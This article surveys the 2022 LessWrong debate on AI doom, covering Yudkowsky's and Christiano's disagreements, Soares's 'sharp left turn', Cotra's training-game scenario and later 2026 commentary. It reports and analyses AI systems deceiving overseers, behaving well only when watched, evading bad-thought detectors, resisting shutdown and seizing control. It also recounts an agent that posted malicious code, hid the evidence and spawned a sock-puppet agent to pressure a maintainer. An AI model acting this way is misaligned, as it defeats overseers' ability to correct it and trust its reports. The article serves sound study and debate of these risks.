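# The 2022 Alignment Forum debate on AI doom: "Death With Dignity", "AGI Ruin" and the responses

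## How did the debate start, and which posts did readers rank highest?

In 2022 a small group of researchers argued in public, mostly on the web forum LessWrong, about whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would kill everyone and whether anyone could prevent it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares thought it very probably would. Paul Christiano agreed that the danger was real but thought it was smaller, and he disputed many of their reasons. Ajeya Cotra also reached a worrying conclusion, but she started from the ordinary ways companies train AI. Katja Grace questioned both the case for doom and the belief that nobody can slow AI down.

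All of them were writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn and do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend. In *AGI Ruin*, the central post on the pessimistic side, Yudkowsky used a much weaker standard, counting an AGI as aligned if it does not kill literally everyone.

The difficulty begins with how developers build these systems. A neural network contains a huge number of adjustable values that nobody sets by hand. In training by gradient descent, a program measures how far the network's output is from the desired one, calculates which way to change each value to shrink the error, and moves every value a small step that way. It repeats this over many examples. Reinforcement learning adds a reward, a score that a human rater or an automatic checker gives to the network's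 behaviour, and the same small steps then make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers can see the scores, but they cannot write a goal directly into the network or simply look inside it to see what goal it has ended up with. Much of the 2022 argument is about what that goal might be.

Yudkowsky and Soares both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had turned to alignment around 2003. MIRI (2024) describes itself as a nonprofit whose mission is to address the most serious hazards from AI smarter than humans. LessWrong, which Yudkowsky founded in 2009, is a general forum for essays on reasoning and AI. The Alignment Forum is a companion site for alignment researchers, whose posts there also appear on LessWrong. The two sites score posts separately. Soares's post from this debate, *Sharp Left Turn*, has 74 points on the Alignment Forum and 272 on LessWrong.

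### The seven posts

Several of the participants had already been arguing with one another for months. The *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* are logs of informal, largely unedited chats between Yudkowsky, Christiano, Cotra and researchers from other organisations, and they open with the question of how hard alignment is. Seven posts then followed between April and December 2022:

- **1 April:** Yudkowsky, *MIRI announces new "Death With Dignity" strategy*, on how to keep working when the odds look hopeless.
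- **5 June:** Yudkowsky, *AGI Ruin*, a long list of reasons to expect alignment to fail.
- **15 June:** Soares, *A central AI alignment problem*, on why an AI's abilities might carry over to new domains while its alignment does not.
- **19 June:** Christiano, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a point-by-point reply to Yudkowsky's list.
- **18 July:** Cotra, *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*.
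- **14 October:** Grace, *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk).
- **22 December:** Grace, *Let's think about slowing down AI*.

MIRI (2022) put *AGI Ruin* and Soares's post into a collection that it presented as following on from the 2021 conversations.

### "Death With Dignity"

Yudkowsky's April post mainly advised people who already believed AI would kill everyone, rather than arguing that it would. He assumed that humanity would not solve alignment in time and therefore could not survive. People who believe this find it hard to keep working, because even a project that doubles the chance of survival seems to move it from 0% to 0%. He suggested that instead of hoping to survive, they try to help humanity die with slightly more dignity, which he defined as an improvement in the log odds of survival.

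If the probability of survival is *p*, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the log odds in base 2 are log₂(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Each doubling of the odds adds one bit. Raising the probability from 0.1% to 0.2% changes the odds from 1:999 to 1:499, a gain of almost exactly one bit. Raising it from 50% to 67% changes the odds from 1:1 to about 2:1, which is also a gain of about one bit. The first increase is only 0.1 percentage points and the second is 17, so using log odds lets a pessimist see progress that would otherwise look like almost nothing.

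The post also contains two warnings. One is against a habit of thought that despair encourages: "we are all dead anyway unless X is true, so let us assume X and plan from there." Yudkowsky complained that people who do this once tend to do it again. Suppose a plan needs three such assumptions, each independent and with a one-in-ten chance of being true. The plan then fits one possible world in a thousand, and its makers have stopped paying attention to the other 999. If good news does arrive, it will probably be in one of those worlds and in a form that nobody planned for. Yudkowsky wanted people to keep planning for the world they actually believed they were in and to be ready to use unexpected good news.

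Yudkowsky also warned against lying and breaking ethical rules in desperation. An imagined questioner in the post proposes exaggerating how much hope there is to raise money. Yudkowsky answered that such schemes work only in thought experiments that leave out the side effects, and that people misled this way would be in no position to help when a real chance appeared. "My ethics aren't for sale at the price point of failure," he wrote. This reasoning depends on the factual claim that no extreme and unethical act would really save the world. One commenter objected that people should take such an act if it improved the odds even very slightly. The reply was that people who estimate such tiny gains often mistake a harmful act for a helpful one. That seems the stronger position, at least for acts with large, obvious harms and a speculative benefit.

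The date caused a lot of confusion. Near the end of the post, the questioner asks whether it is all an April Fools' joke. Yudkowsky replies that of course it is, then advises the questioner to decide by working out what is true. A MIRI colleague then explained, in a clarification that Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed, that the title was a joke, because a high estimate of the risk is not a strategy, and that the exchange about April Fools' Day was also a joke. The rest was sincere, though some expressions, such as a 0% chance, were loose.

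According to the same comment, MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk and did not require its staff to adopt the outlook. Its research leaders tended to think the chance of success was very low, but the staff were more divided. In a survey a year earlier, five MIRI researchers had put the risk at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. These answers show disagreement but are too few to describe the whole organisation.

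### Objections to the framing

Many readers disliked the post, mostly for its effect on morale. In the top comment, a reader argued that, whatever the odds, making a dignified death the goal amounts emotionally to giving up, and that people who adopt it will not fight as hard. Other comments were mixed. One reader was in tears, and another decided to start working on alignment because of the post, having concluded that the experts could not be relied on to solve the problem. A colleague of Yudkowsky's replied that aiming for dignity and fighting to win guard against different mistakes, since people who refuse to contemplate defeat may lose sight of reality and people who contemplate nothing else may lose the will to work. The colleague advised readers to try both attitudes and keep whichever helped. Nobody measured the post's overall effect, and the comments are a poor sample because people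 with strong reactions are the most likely to write one.

Jeffrey Ladish proposed the best-known alternative on 6 April in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022). The phrase comes from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is far behind should stop trying to limit the damage, work out which cards could still win the game (the "outs"), and play as if they will draw one, however unlikely. Ladish accepted for the sake of argument that humanity was probably doomed and that people should maximise the log odds of survival. He thought his strategy was the same as Yudkowsky's and only the mindset differed. To most people, "dying with dignity" suggests a terminally ill patient accepting the end, while playing to your outs means still trying to win. He also reported that a leading alignment researcher had lost motivation because of Yudkowsky's constant message that every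 plan would fail.

Several people objected to the analogy because a card player knows what is in the deck, while nobody knows all the ways humanity might survive AI. They said a person who acts on the few that come to mind may wreck others without noticing. One critic added that damaging plans are much easier to carry out than helpful ones, so the slogan could do net harm even if it inspired most readers and misled only a few. Another doubted that it would work for a hundred people without shared leadership, who might each pursue a different out and interfere with one another. Ladish answered that someone who knows of no outs should start by looking for them, and that people drawn to rash, destructive plans tend to be bad at executing them.

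The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Yudkowsky's and Ladish's versions ask people to do the same work. One defender of Yudkowsky's wording argued that people can often tell which of two plans is more dignified even when both seem to leave no chance of survival, so comparing plans by dignity picks up differences that direct estimates of the odds miss. If that is true, the framing is useful even though it sounds grim; otherwise, Ladish's version has the advantage of being less discouraging. Neither side offered evidence beyond its own experience.

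### Why use log odds?

A more technical objection was that log odds are the wrong thing to maximise, because the expected value of an action depends on how much it changes the probability of survival. One commenter showed how the two measures can conflict, using a choice between a fixed 0.5% chance of survival and a gamble that leaves the chance at either 0.1% or 1%, with each result equally likely. The gamble gives an average chance of 0.55%, so anyone who wants humanity to survive should take it. But someone who averages the log odds will treat the gamble as equivalent to a chance of only about 0.32% and turn it down. The same person might even avoid learning how bad the situation is, because information spreads the estimates out, which lowers the average log odds when probabilities are low.

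The defence in the thread compared the measure to managing a gambler's bankroll. A gambler who expects many more bets should refuse one with a 51% chance of doubling the money and a 49% chance of losing all of it, even though its expected return is positive, because losing everything would end the betting. Similarly, when the chance of survival is near zero and many more opportunities lie ahead, it makes sense to collect small multiplicative gains. The long-run aim is still to increase the probability of survival. This answers the objection, but it makes log odds a rule of thumb for choosing the next step rather than something to value for its own sake.

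Christiano disagreed with most of the post's factual claims and disliked most of its wording, but he gave a better reason for keeping the measure. It lets optimists and pessimists agree about how useful a piece of work is. In his example, an important research success might lower his estimate of the risk of doom from 20% to 10% and Yudkowsky's from 99% to 98%. The risk falls by half in the first case and by about a hundredth in the second, but the odds of survival roughly double in both, a gain of about one bit.

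The same thread also contains a simple model in which this holds exactly. Suppose alignment succeeds if the quality of the research exceeds a threshold *T*, and that quality is an average level *m* plus random variation that follows a logistic distribution with spread *s*. The natural log odds of success are then (*m* − *T*)/*s*. Raising *m* by one unit adds 1/*s* to the log odds, whatever *T* is. Two people who disagree completely about *T*, and therefore about how doomed humanity is, can still agree about what the research contributed.

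Sharing a unit does not settle how much anyone should sacrifice to gain another bit. In the earlier example, gaining a bit at 50% raises the probability of survival about 170 times as much as gaining one at 0.1%. A person comparing alignment work with another good cause therefore also needs to estimate the probability of survival, which optimists and pessimists still disagree about.

### How readers ranked the posts

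LessWrong holds a yearly vote on older posts, the LessWrong Review, so that readers can judge them after the initial excitement has passed. The organisers' announcement, *The LessWrong 2022 Review*, set out three phases running from December 2023 to January 2024. Users first cast preliminary votes, then reviewed posts with at least two votes, and finally voted on every post with at least one review. *Voting Results for the 2022 Review* reports that 5,330 posts appeared in 2022, 168 of them reached the final vote, and 333 people cast 5,007 votes.

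A voter could give a post 1 (good), 4 (quite important) or 9, which the announcement described as a crucial piece of intellectual progress. Negative votes were also possible. Each voter had 500 points, and stronger votes used disproportionately more of them: 1 point for a vote of 1, 10 for a 4 and 45 for a 9. Eleven votes of 9 would use nearly all the points, and anyone who went over 500 had all their votes scaled down.

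The published list starts at 0, so each rank below is one higher than the number printed there. The last column shows each post's ordinary LessWrong score, taken from a later listing. This score comes from votes that users can cast at any time.

| Rank in the Review | Post | Author | LessWrong score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | *AGI Ruin* | Yudkowsky | 929 |
| 2nd | *Death With Dignity* | Yudkowsky | 354 |
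| 3rd | *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* | Christiano | 898 |
| 4th | *Let's think about slowing down AI* | Grace | 551 |
| 10th | *Without specific countermeasures* | Cotra | 368 |
| 18th | *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* | Grace | 371 |
| 43rd | *A central AI alignment problem* | Soares | 272 |

Posts from this debate took the first four places in the Review. *Death With Dignity* ranked much higher there than it did by ordinary score, where about two dozen posts from 2022 equalled or beat it. Soares's post came lowest of the seven, but his longer follow-up, on how various research plans miss the hard parts of alignment, came 14th.

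The voters were a small and fairly committed group. The announcement limited voting to accounts registered before January 2022, while the notice that opened the final phase said before 2021. Under either rule, anyone who had joined because of these posts could not vote. The 121 voters with at least 1,000 karma (points earned from other users' votes) cast 2,801 of the 5,007 votes, or 56%. The ranking therefore reflects what established users of LessWrong, a site Yudkowsky founded, valued. It does not show what AI researchers in general thought.

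The organisers asked whether a post had helped people think and had stood up to further scrutiny. A reader could say yes to that and still reject the post's conclusion, so the ranking is not a poll on whether the posts were right. When *Death With Dignity* first appeared, one user who put the chance of success at about 30% upvoted it anyway, because they thought people should state their beliefs openly. Written reviews did not have to be favourable either, and *Critical review of Christiano’s disagreements with Yudkowsky* was an entry in this same Review. Voters placed Yudkowsky's list first and Christiano's rebuttal of much of it third, which makes sense if they judged both worth reading but would be hard to explain as a verdict on who had won.

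## Why did Yudkowsky expect alignment to fail, and where did Christiano disagree?

Yudkowsky introduced *AGI Ruin* as a "poorly organized list of individual rants". Its 43 numbered points make the case that alignment will fail even by the low standard of leaving some survivors. In MIRI's copy, he writes that he would gladly accept an AGI that did one world-saving job with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He thought almost all the difficulty lay in getting from certain extinction to anything better, and that slightly more effort after that would probably bring the risk below 5%.

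Yudkowsky thought ordinary science could solve alignment given a century and unlimited retries, but that nobody would get either. If a textbook arrived from a hundred years in the future, he wrote, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) in six months, because the book would contain the simple methods that work. For decades, researchers built neural networks around a complicated function called the sigmoid, then found that a trivial one, which replaces negative numbers with zero, works much better. Yudkowsky expected the first attempt to align a dangerous AI to depend on the equivalent of sigmoids.

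### From one try to no survivors

Yudkowsky's argument starts with the first critical try, the first time anyone runs an AI able to kill everyone. Developers can learn from weaker systems beforehand, but if alignment fails on this try, nobody will be left to correct it. He also thought they would have little time, guessing that two years after the leading developer could destroy the world, five others could too. A careful leader who built only a weak, harmless AI would therefore not stop a less careful rival from destroying the world, perhaps six months later.

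He concluded that the leader must use its AGI for a pivotal act, a single large action that stops anyone else from building a dangerous one. His example was burning all GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI. He said he did not recommend this and had picked it as a mild overestimate of the power required. In his view, no pivotal act is both weak enough to be safe and strong enough to work. He reasoned that people could already carry one out without AGI if modest abilities were enough, and that an AI able to work out the things people cannot would already be dangerous.

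So developers have to train the system while it is too weak to kill them and then rely on it once it is strong enough to do so. This creates a distribution shift, meaning that the AI later meets situations that differ from those in its training. Yudkowsky expected good behaviour to break down under such a large shift, partly because he thought abilities generalise further than alignment does.

Yudkowsky did not think that checking an AI's plans, behavior or internals would save anyone. He argued that people cannot foresee all the effects of a plan that relies on facts they do not know, and that a deceptive AI can behave well whenever someone is watching. Looking inside the network would not help either, in his view, if nobody could tell from its numbers whether it was planning to kill its operators. In point 27 of "AGI Ruin", he added that training an AI against a detector of bad thoughts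 produces partly better thoughts and partly bad thoughts that the detector misses.

Yudkowsky's argument depends heavily on the need for a pivotal act. If developers could hold off rivals by slower, more ordinary means, they could work for longer with systems weak enough for people to check.

### What Christiano accepted

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano listed 19 agreements and 27 disagreements. He agreed that powerful AI has a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, perhaps in an abrupt coup, and that such systems could arrive soon and there might be no warning that everyone accepts. He expected AI to transform the world beyond recognition within years rather than decades of first having a large impact, with a real chance of it taking only months. In 2019 he had been 50-50 on whether humanity would rise to a challenge like this, and COVID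 made him less confident. He also thought no existing alignment plan was especially likely to work without a lot of iteration, and he endorsed working to improve the log odds of success.

A researcher closer to Yudkowsky's side wrote the critical review of Christiano's post for the LessWrong Review, and traced the disagreements to three sources. Christiano expected gradual progress shared among many companies, while Yudkowsky expected sudden jumps. Christiano also put more trust in "prosaic" alignment, which means making today's training methods safe by testing and improving them. Finally, the two men disagreed about how to argue, in particular how much weight to give an expert's intuition when the expert cannot explain it.

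Other researchers split in a similar way. Eight members of DeepMind's alignment team responded to Yudkowsky's list in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*. They agreed most with nine of the 43 points, including that an unaligned superintelligence could easily take over. They disagreed most with four, including the need for a pivotal act and the claim that a world likely to survive would already have a plan. Another 16 points divided them most. Several people accepted a statement but doubted that it made catastrophe much more likely, and the survey did not record these judgments separately. The eight had read the list closely, but they all worked at one company and are not a representative sample of the field.

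### Do experiments teach enough before the critical try?

Yudkowsky expected many problems to stay hidden until AI is dangerous. One is that an AI may deliberately act more aligned than it is. If this problem falls about midway in the order in which problems naturally arise, roughly half of them will appear only after AIs have begun to deceive their developers. Researchers could try to produce the later problems early, in a laboratory, but they would have to predict all the really dangerous ones, reproduce them in the right form and find solutions that still work in a much more capable system.

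Christiano accepted that there is only one critical try, but he thought researchers could learn a lot before it by building small models of alignment failures and studying deception directly. The later problems hardly matter unless researchers solve deception, and once they do, they can study those problems next. He also saw no need for one enormous leap, because developers keep training their systems as intelligence gradually increases. He thought having one try mainly made the institutional problem harder, since companies can build valuable products without solving alignment and nothing forces them to wait.

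Yudkowsky later clarified that he did not think experiments were useless. In a comment under the critical review, he wrote that finding the answer would be impossibly hard even with some safe attempts on weaker systems, and that humanity should back off and augment its own intelligence first. So he and Christiano disagree about how much experiments can teach. In the DeepMind survey, all four comments on the critical try mostly agreed with Yudkowsky, but two called his point misleading for the reason Christiano gave.

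AI systems have shown some deception well before any of them could kill everyone. Christiano pointed to a 2026 safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, as Field reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026). To complete a challenge, an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When a human maintainer got in its way, it hid the evidence and created a second agent, which posed as a user and argued that the request was reasonable. Researchers can study behaviour like this now, as Christiano hoped. Yudkowsky doubted whether a remedy found this way would still work in a much more capable system.

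The DeepMind team had mixed views on point 27, about training against a detector. One member agreed with it, one was unsure how much it would matter in practice, and one mostly agreed but thought such training might produce either a deceptive model or an aligned one. The survey proposed experiments to find out how far training selects for undetectable bad behaviour. But such experiments are less informative when the system can tell it is being tested. In a November 2026 lecture, reported in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), Christiano said that AI systems can notice they are being tested and already adjust to what they think the evaluator wants.

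### Does anyone need a pivotal act?

Christiano thought it was misguided to assume that a single decisive step was needed. He argued that aligned AI could reduce the danger in many smaller ways, for example by advancing alignment research or giving people convincing demonstrations of the risk. It could also use up what he called "free energy", the unclaimed opportunities that an unaligned AI might otherwise exploit to grow explosively.

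Christiano also objected that a company powerful enough to shut down the world's computers could dictate a new world order, and that governments would rightly see it as a threat to their existence. He thought Yudkowsky underestimated how strongly they would react. Persuading governments to restrict dangerous AI would be an unusual success, but he gave it much better odds than Yudkowsky gave human survival.

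Yudkowsky argued that gentler proposals would not stop the next developer. Using an AI to improve public debate with well-sourced arguments might be nice, he wrote, but a rival could still destroy the world six months later. This objection is fair against any plan that only produces goodwill, but weaker against one in which better evidence leads to enforceable limits.

Of the five comments on this point in the DeepMind survey, one mostly agreed with Yudkowsky, two were unsure and two disagreed. Some commenters accepted that the period of acute danger has to end, but thought people could end it gradually, without a sudden move by a small group. On that view, Yudkowsky was right that someone has to deal with the rivals, but he had not shown that this takes an AI powerful enough to burn every GPU.

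### Will AI speed up alignment research before it is dangerous?

Yudkowsky argued that useful and dangerous abilities come together. Just as a system that can learn to drive red cars can also drive blue ones, an AI capable enough to save humanity will also be capable enough to threaten it. Christiano expected AIs to help gradually, at first in small ways such as suggesting ideas, spotting flaws and proposing changes. By the time they could double the pace of AI research, they could also greatly speed up alignment research. He did not think this solved the problem. After a commenter objected, he withdrew a stronger claim, that AIs would make human alignment researchers obsolete well before they had a superhuman understanding of the world.

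By 2026 people were arguing over how much of that help had arrived. In the comments on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, by the LessWrong user lc, one commenter thought that AI had already produced stronger published results in safety research than in research on making AI more capable. The commenter cited an automated search that discovered new ways of attacking language models, and an automated researcher working on how weaker supervisors can train stronger models. The commenter argued that much safety research needs little computing power, so automated researchers can make more attempts for the same budget. Someone replied that neither example is central to aligning a superintelligence.

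Training works best where a program can score the result, and many of the hardest alignment questions can't be scored this way. The critical review already included a warning that goals may be easier to specify for AI research than for alignment research, which would make it easier to train AIs to do AI research. A commenter on lc's post made the same argument, saying that AIs were much better at software than at conceptual safety work, and that developers could probably reach self-improving AI using only tasks whose results are easy to check. lc replied, compatibly with that argument, that companies can also train models for safety tasks such as catching cheating or reviewing records of other models' behaviour. Christiano seems to have been right that AI would become useful for alignment early, but survival may depend on whether alignment research speeds up as much as the work that makes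 AI more powerful.

### Is checking work easier than producing it?

People can use an AI that does a task better than they can if they can reliably check its work. Yudkowsky thought checking would fail for anything powerful enough to matter. He compared it to showing someone in the thirteenth century the design of an air conditioner. They could study every part and still not understand why cold air comes out, because the machine uses physical laws they do not know. An AI may also be trying to fool the person checking.

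Christiano called this probably wrong and clearly overconfident. In almost every field of research and development, he wrote, checking work is much easier than producing it. The critical review agreed but doubted that any safety scheme built on this could be foolproof. lc gave an example from computer security, where AI agents investigate far more than lc can but do basically nothing that lc could not understand if they explained it. The example shows that a much more productive worker can still be easy to follow, but it does not cover a worker who is trying to deceive people.

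Both comments in the DeepMind survey on whether people could check a world-saving plan were against Yudkowsky's view. One was based on Christiano's reason, and the other was an objection to the idea of a pivotal act. The team was closer to Yudkowsky on his related claim that nobody can tell from an AGI's output what the real-world consequences will be. Two members at least mostly accepted this, though one suggested that people might be able to check the AI's reasoning instead.

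Alignment research may also be harder to check than most work. One commenter under lc's post argued that the alignment tasks that matter most have solutions that are hard to verify. Another thought that people could in principle understand an AI's design for a machine that burns GPUs, but that this might take months or years, which could be longer than they have. If so, checking a design could be easier than producing it and still take too long.

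### Has Yudkowsky earned his confidence?

Christiano's broadest complaint was that Yudkowsky "makes confident assertions that are much stronger than anything suggested by actual argument." One example was corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let its operators correct it or shut it down. Yudkowsky pointed out that MIRI had tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that would allow this. Christiano replied that society had spent very little effort on alignment, and that MIRI would probably fail at most problems that established research fields routinely solve. He therefore thought MIRI's failure showed little about whether corrigibility was possible.

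Christiano also doubted Yudkowsky's forecasting record. Yudkowsky had wrongly predicted that physicists were mistaken about the Higgs boson, and had expected real AI to come from a small group rather than a large industry. Christiano argued that if the past 20 years supported Yudkowsky's intuitions, Yudkowsky should be able to make better forecasts than people who did not share them. Christiano offered to make competing predictions.

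The critical review was sympathetic to this but pointed out that uncertainty favours pessimism over optimism. Leaving something important out of a rocket's design is much more likely to blow it up than to make it more efficient. Aligning a powerful AI may be similar, since there are many ways to fail and few to succeed. That is a strong reason to worry, but it does not justify Yudkowsky's near-certainty.

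So far, Christiano's forecasts have mostly held up better than Yudkowsky's. Christiano predicted in 2022 that AIs would learn large projects by practising smaller tasks with quick feedback and then combining those skills in collaboration with people. In April 2026, lc judged that this described current training well, and that four years of progress had fit Christiano's views better than Yudkowsky's. Commenters thought the gap was smaller. One recalled that Christiano had lost a bet about the International Mathematical Olympiad, and reported that Christiano now gave only a 40% chance to the gradual economic takeoff he had once expected. According to lc, Yudkowsky usually responds that he can know where AI will end up without being able to predict the path. That may be true, but it makes his confidence very hard to test before it is too late.

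### Christiano's warning in November 2026

Christiano has since become much more alarmed. He opened his Hinton Lectures in Toronto by saying that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells, *Driverless*, 2026). He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. In an interview a few days later (Patel, *Paul Christiano*, 2026), he said the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%. He saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down.

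His view has changed most on timing. In 2022 he gave about a 40% chance that AI would have a large impact on the world by 2040, according to a reader who discussed it with him that year. By 2026 he had seen AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic produce hundreds of mathematical results in about a month. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) lists this among his reasons for changing his view.

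Christiano's estimate still differs from Yudkowsky's. By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge and people could not stop them. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die, but his definition includes futures in which humanity survives without control. *AGI Ruin* counts any survivors as success, so some of those futures would count as successful alignment by its standard.

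His remedies also remain close to his 2022 position. He wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, which he thinks would take months. This is a company policy rather than a pivotal act. According to Patel's summary, he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control, and the hope is that AIs will work out a solution as they rapidly improve. He was already counting on AI to help with alignment in 2022, but he now expects much less time for that help.

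## Could an AI that behaves well in training still turn against people?

Soares and Cotra both argued that an AI's good behaviour in training and pre-release tests is weak evidence about what it will do once it is powerful. Soares expected its alignment to break when its abilities spread to new domains. Cotra thought ordinary training could teach an AI from the start to please its graders, which would become deadly once people no longer controlled the grades.

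### Soares's sharp left turn

In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares predicted that some team would eventually build an AI able to master physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the whole world. He expected it to have had little specific training for the things it did best. He called this point the sharp left turn, and expected alignment to fail there.

He argues that many different tasks teach the same general skills. When an AI reasons badly, it makes wrong predictions, and training corrects its reasoning. That correction also helps with other tasks, much as learning to count apples helps with counting coins. Training doesn't correct goals in the same way, because two goals that lead to the same actions in every training task earn the same score, even if they would lead to very different actions elsewhere. Yudkowsky made the same argument in points 21 and 22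 of *AGI Ruin*, where he wrote that intelligence has a fairly simple core that training can find, but alignment does not.

Soares also expected growing abilities to undermine whatever alignment the AI had. An AI can achieve almost any goal better if it keeps running, so a capable planner has a reason to avoid shutdown. Yudkowsky compared training an AI to accept shutdown with teaching a system arithmetic and then insisting that 222 + 222 = 555. The system might learn the exception but would probably drop it on unfamiliar problems.

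Soares invented a lab called OpenMind to show how this could take developers by surprise. The lab trains its AI in video games and simulations, where it learns to pursue objectives that the operators describe in English. It learns to let certain characters remove it from a game, which is meant to teach it to accept shutdown. It also learns not to strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft, and it answers moral questions as well as it answers other questions. The staff conclude that alignment was easy. Then the AI takes the sharp left turn. Its training against wishful thinking still works, because clear thinking is useful everywhere, but its training to accept shutdown stops working, and it begins to deceive the operators when that helps it.

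Soares's main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on more of their genes, which biologists call inclusive genetic fitness. It gave people hunger and sexual desire rather than a desire for fitness itself, and in the environment where they evolved, this had much the same effect. When people became able to reshape that environment, they invented condoms, which let them satisfy sexual desire without passing on their genes. Yudkowsky argued more generally in point 16 that training hard on an exact target does not create a mind that pursues that target. In point 15 he added that the failure can come late and all at once. By his rough figures, farming began 40,000 years into humanity's 50,000-year rise, and even farming did not immediately break the link between what people pursued and genetic fitness. Modern technology then broke it in one quick burst.

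None of this requires recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly makes itself smarter. Soares noted that humans far outperform other animals without being able to redesign their own brains.

He also considered the objection that nothing could prove him wrong. He wrote that a technical understanding of intelligence might change his mind, and so might seeing AI pass certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn, although he could not say in advance which levels. A superintelligence that never took the turn would convince him, but too late to matter. He did not think a language model's skill at moral questions was much evidence either way. He thought most of the advance evidence was already in, and admitted that sceptics would therefore probably stay sceptical until it was too late. It was fair of him to name these conditions beforehand, but they leave very little evidence that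 could count against his view before it is too late to act.

*Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1* (Vika, Varma and colleagues, 2022), a post by DeepMind researchers, splits the prediction into three claims: an AI's abilities spread to many domains, the alignment methods that used to work fail during this transition, and people cannot step in because they either do not notice or cannot find a solution in time. Two further claims are optional: that abilities in different domains spread at the same time, and that they do so in a sudden jump. Someone can therefore reject the "sharp" part and still worry, because a transition lasting several years would be dangerous if the old methods stopped working and nobody found new ones.

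### Is evolution a good comparison?

Christiano thought natural selection was a weak analogy, because developers can deliberately shape what they train. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he proposed animal breeding instead. He expected that humans bred for friendliness and corrigibility would be friendly and corrigible across the range of behaviour humans show today. If the smartest of the friendly humans kept running the programme carefully, it might break down only at a level far beyond present human abilities. This fits his point that training is continuous, so alignment doesn't have to survive a single huge leap. But he agreed that an AI learns how the world works more reliably than it learns a habit such as "generally being nice".

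A later LessWrong post, *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, developed the comparison using dogs. People bred them to live with humans, and many breeds hardly ever attack anyone unprovoked. Gradient descent should be more precise than breeding, since it adjusts every value in the network directly, while a breeder has to wait for a useful mutation. Language models can also represent complicated ideas such as human welfare, which a dog's genes cannot. The post concedes that knowing what people want is different from wanting it, and describes a scenario in which superintelligent dogs replace humanity with owners they like better. Breeding has also had many unwanted results, such as pugs that struggle to breathe, so the comparison supports cautious hope at most.

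Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, commented under Soares's post that AI development will resemble evolution in some ways and differ in others, and that any solution to alignment will use at least one of the differences. He concluded that the example of humans can't show which proposals will fail. He also asked why an AI should start pursuing goals coherently before it becomes superhuman at science, or around the same time. Even if both abilities have the same underlying structure, he argued, one could arrive much later than the other. He compared this to matter and energy, which are equivalent, though people who learned to harness enormous amounts of energy still couldn't make large amounts of matter from it.

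In a follow-up post, Soares answered an objection close to Christiano's, that each step of training teaches the AI a little about what to aim for as well as how to achieve it. He replied that this assumes all of the AI's abilities come from training. Much of what modern humans can do comes from culture and textbooks rather than genes, and he expected an AI to gain many of its abilities similarly, by learning for itself. He argued that those gains would not also make it aligned. The main disagreement seems to be about where an AI's new abilities will come from. Developers have many chances to correct its goals if their training produces most of those abilities, but they may have far fewer if the AI can teach itself.

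Steven Byrnes reviewed both sides in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025) and built his account around this kind of learning. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, because they produce ideas, keep the ones that make sense and build on them. An AI that could do this in any field would keep changing its situation, because each discovery would give it options its developers had never considered. In early 2025, Byrnes thought publicly available models could not yet do this to any significant degree.

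Byrnes agreed that evolution was a poor analogy and replaced it with a story about a minor god called Ev, who designs humans 100,000 years ago. Ev wants them to have high genetic fitness, so she makes them like sweet food and dislike pain. She tests them in prehistoric Africa, where they do well, and then leaves them alone. When she returns, they are eating ice cream, playing video games and taking hormonal contraceptives. Ev is like an AI developer who deliberately designs and tests a system but cannot foresee what it will do after it has transformed its world.

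The optimists in Byrnes's review replied that alignment should generalise further than abilities, because people find it easier to know what they want than how to get it. Someone who doesn't know how to make a deadly virus can still be against making one. Similarly, an AI that learned human preferences could apply them to technologies nobody has invented yet. Byrnes accepted that this works while people take part in each step and can judge each discovery. But he ended up "mostly pessimistic", doubting that people would stay so closely involved and unsure whether an AI's good motives would survive long periods of learning on its own.

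After discussing a related difficulty with Soares, Holden Karnofsky concluded in *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* (2023) that training an AI to do important scientific research could make it dangerous in the way Soares feared, but that this was much less likely than Soares thought, at least with some training methods. The evolution argument shows that drives which produce good behaviour in one environment can produce different behaviour in another, but not how often this will happen when the designers can watch, test and intervene.

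### Cotra's training game

Cotra reached a similar conclusion without relying on evolution. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, she argued that a takeover is more likely than not under three assumptions:

- Companies race to build the most powerful AI they can, without pausing before it could defeat humanity.
- They train it with human feedback on diverse tasks, and scaling up this method is enough to produce an AI that can advance science by itself.
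- They work hard on everyday safety but take only basic precautions against a takeover.

She wanted to know what would happen if companies were this reckless, so that people could see what better precautions would have to achieve. She was not predicting that they would be. Her example is a company called Magma that trains a single model, Alex. She did not expect events to be so simple, but thought the argument would apply to more realistic cases.

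Alex first learns to predict text and video, then to imitate what people do on a computer. Magma then trains it with reinforcement learning on tasks such as writing software, playing games and giving business advice, with rewards from human raters and automatic scores. Magma wants Alex to be honest and tells its raters to penalise lies. To do this work well, Alex has to understand the world, including the fact that it is a model in training and that its raters have particular beliefs and weaknesses. Cotra compared Alex to an English student who knows how a professor's politics affect the grades.

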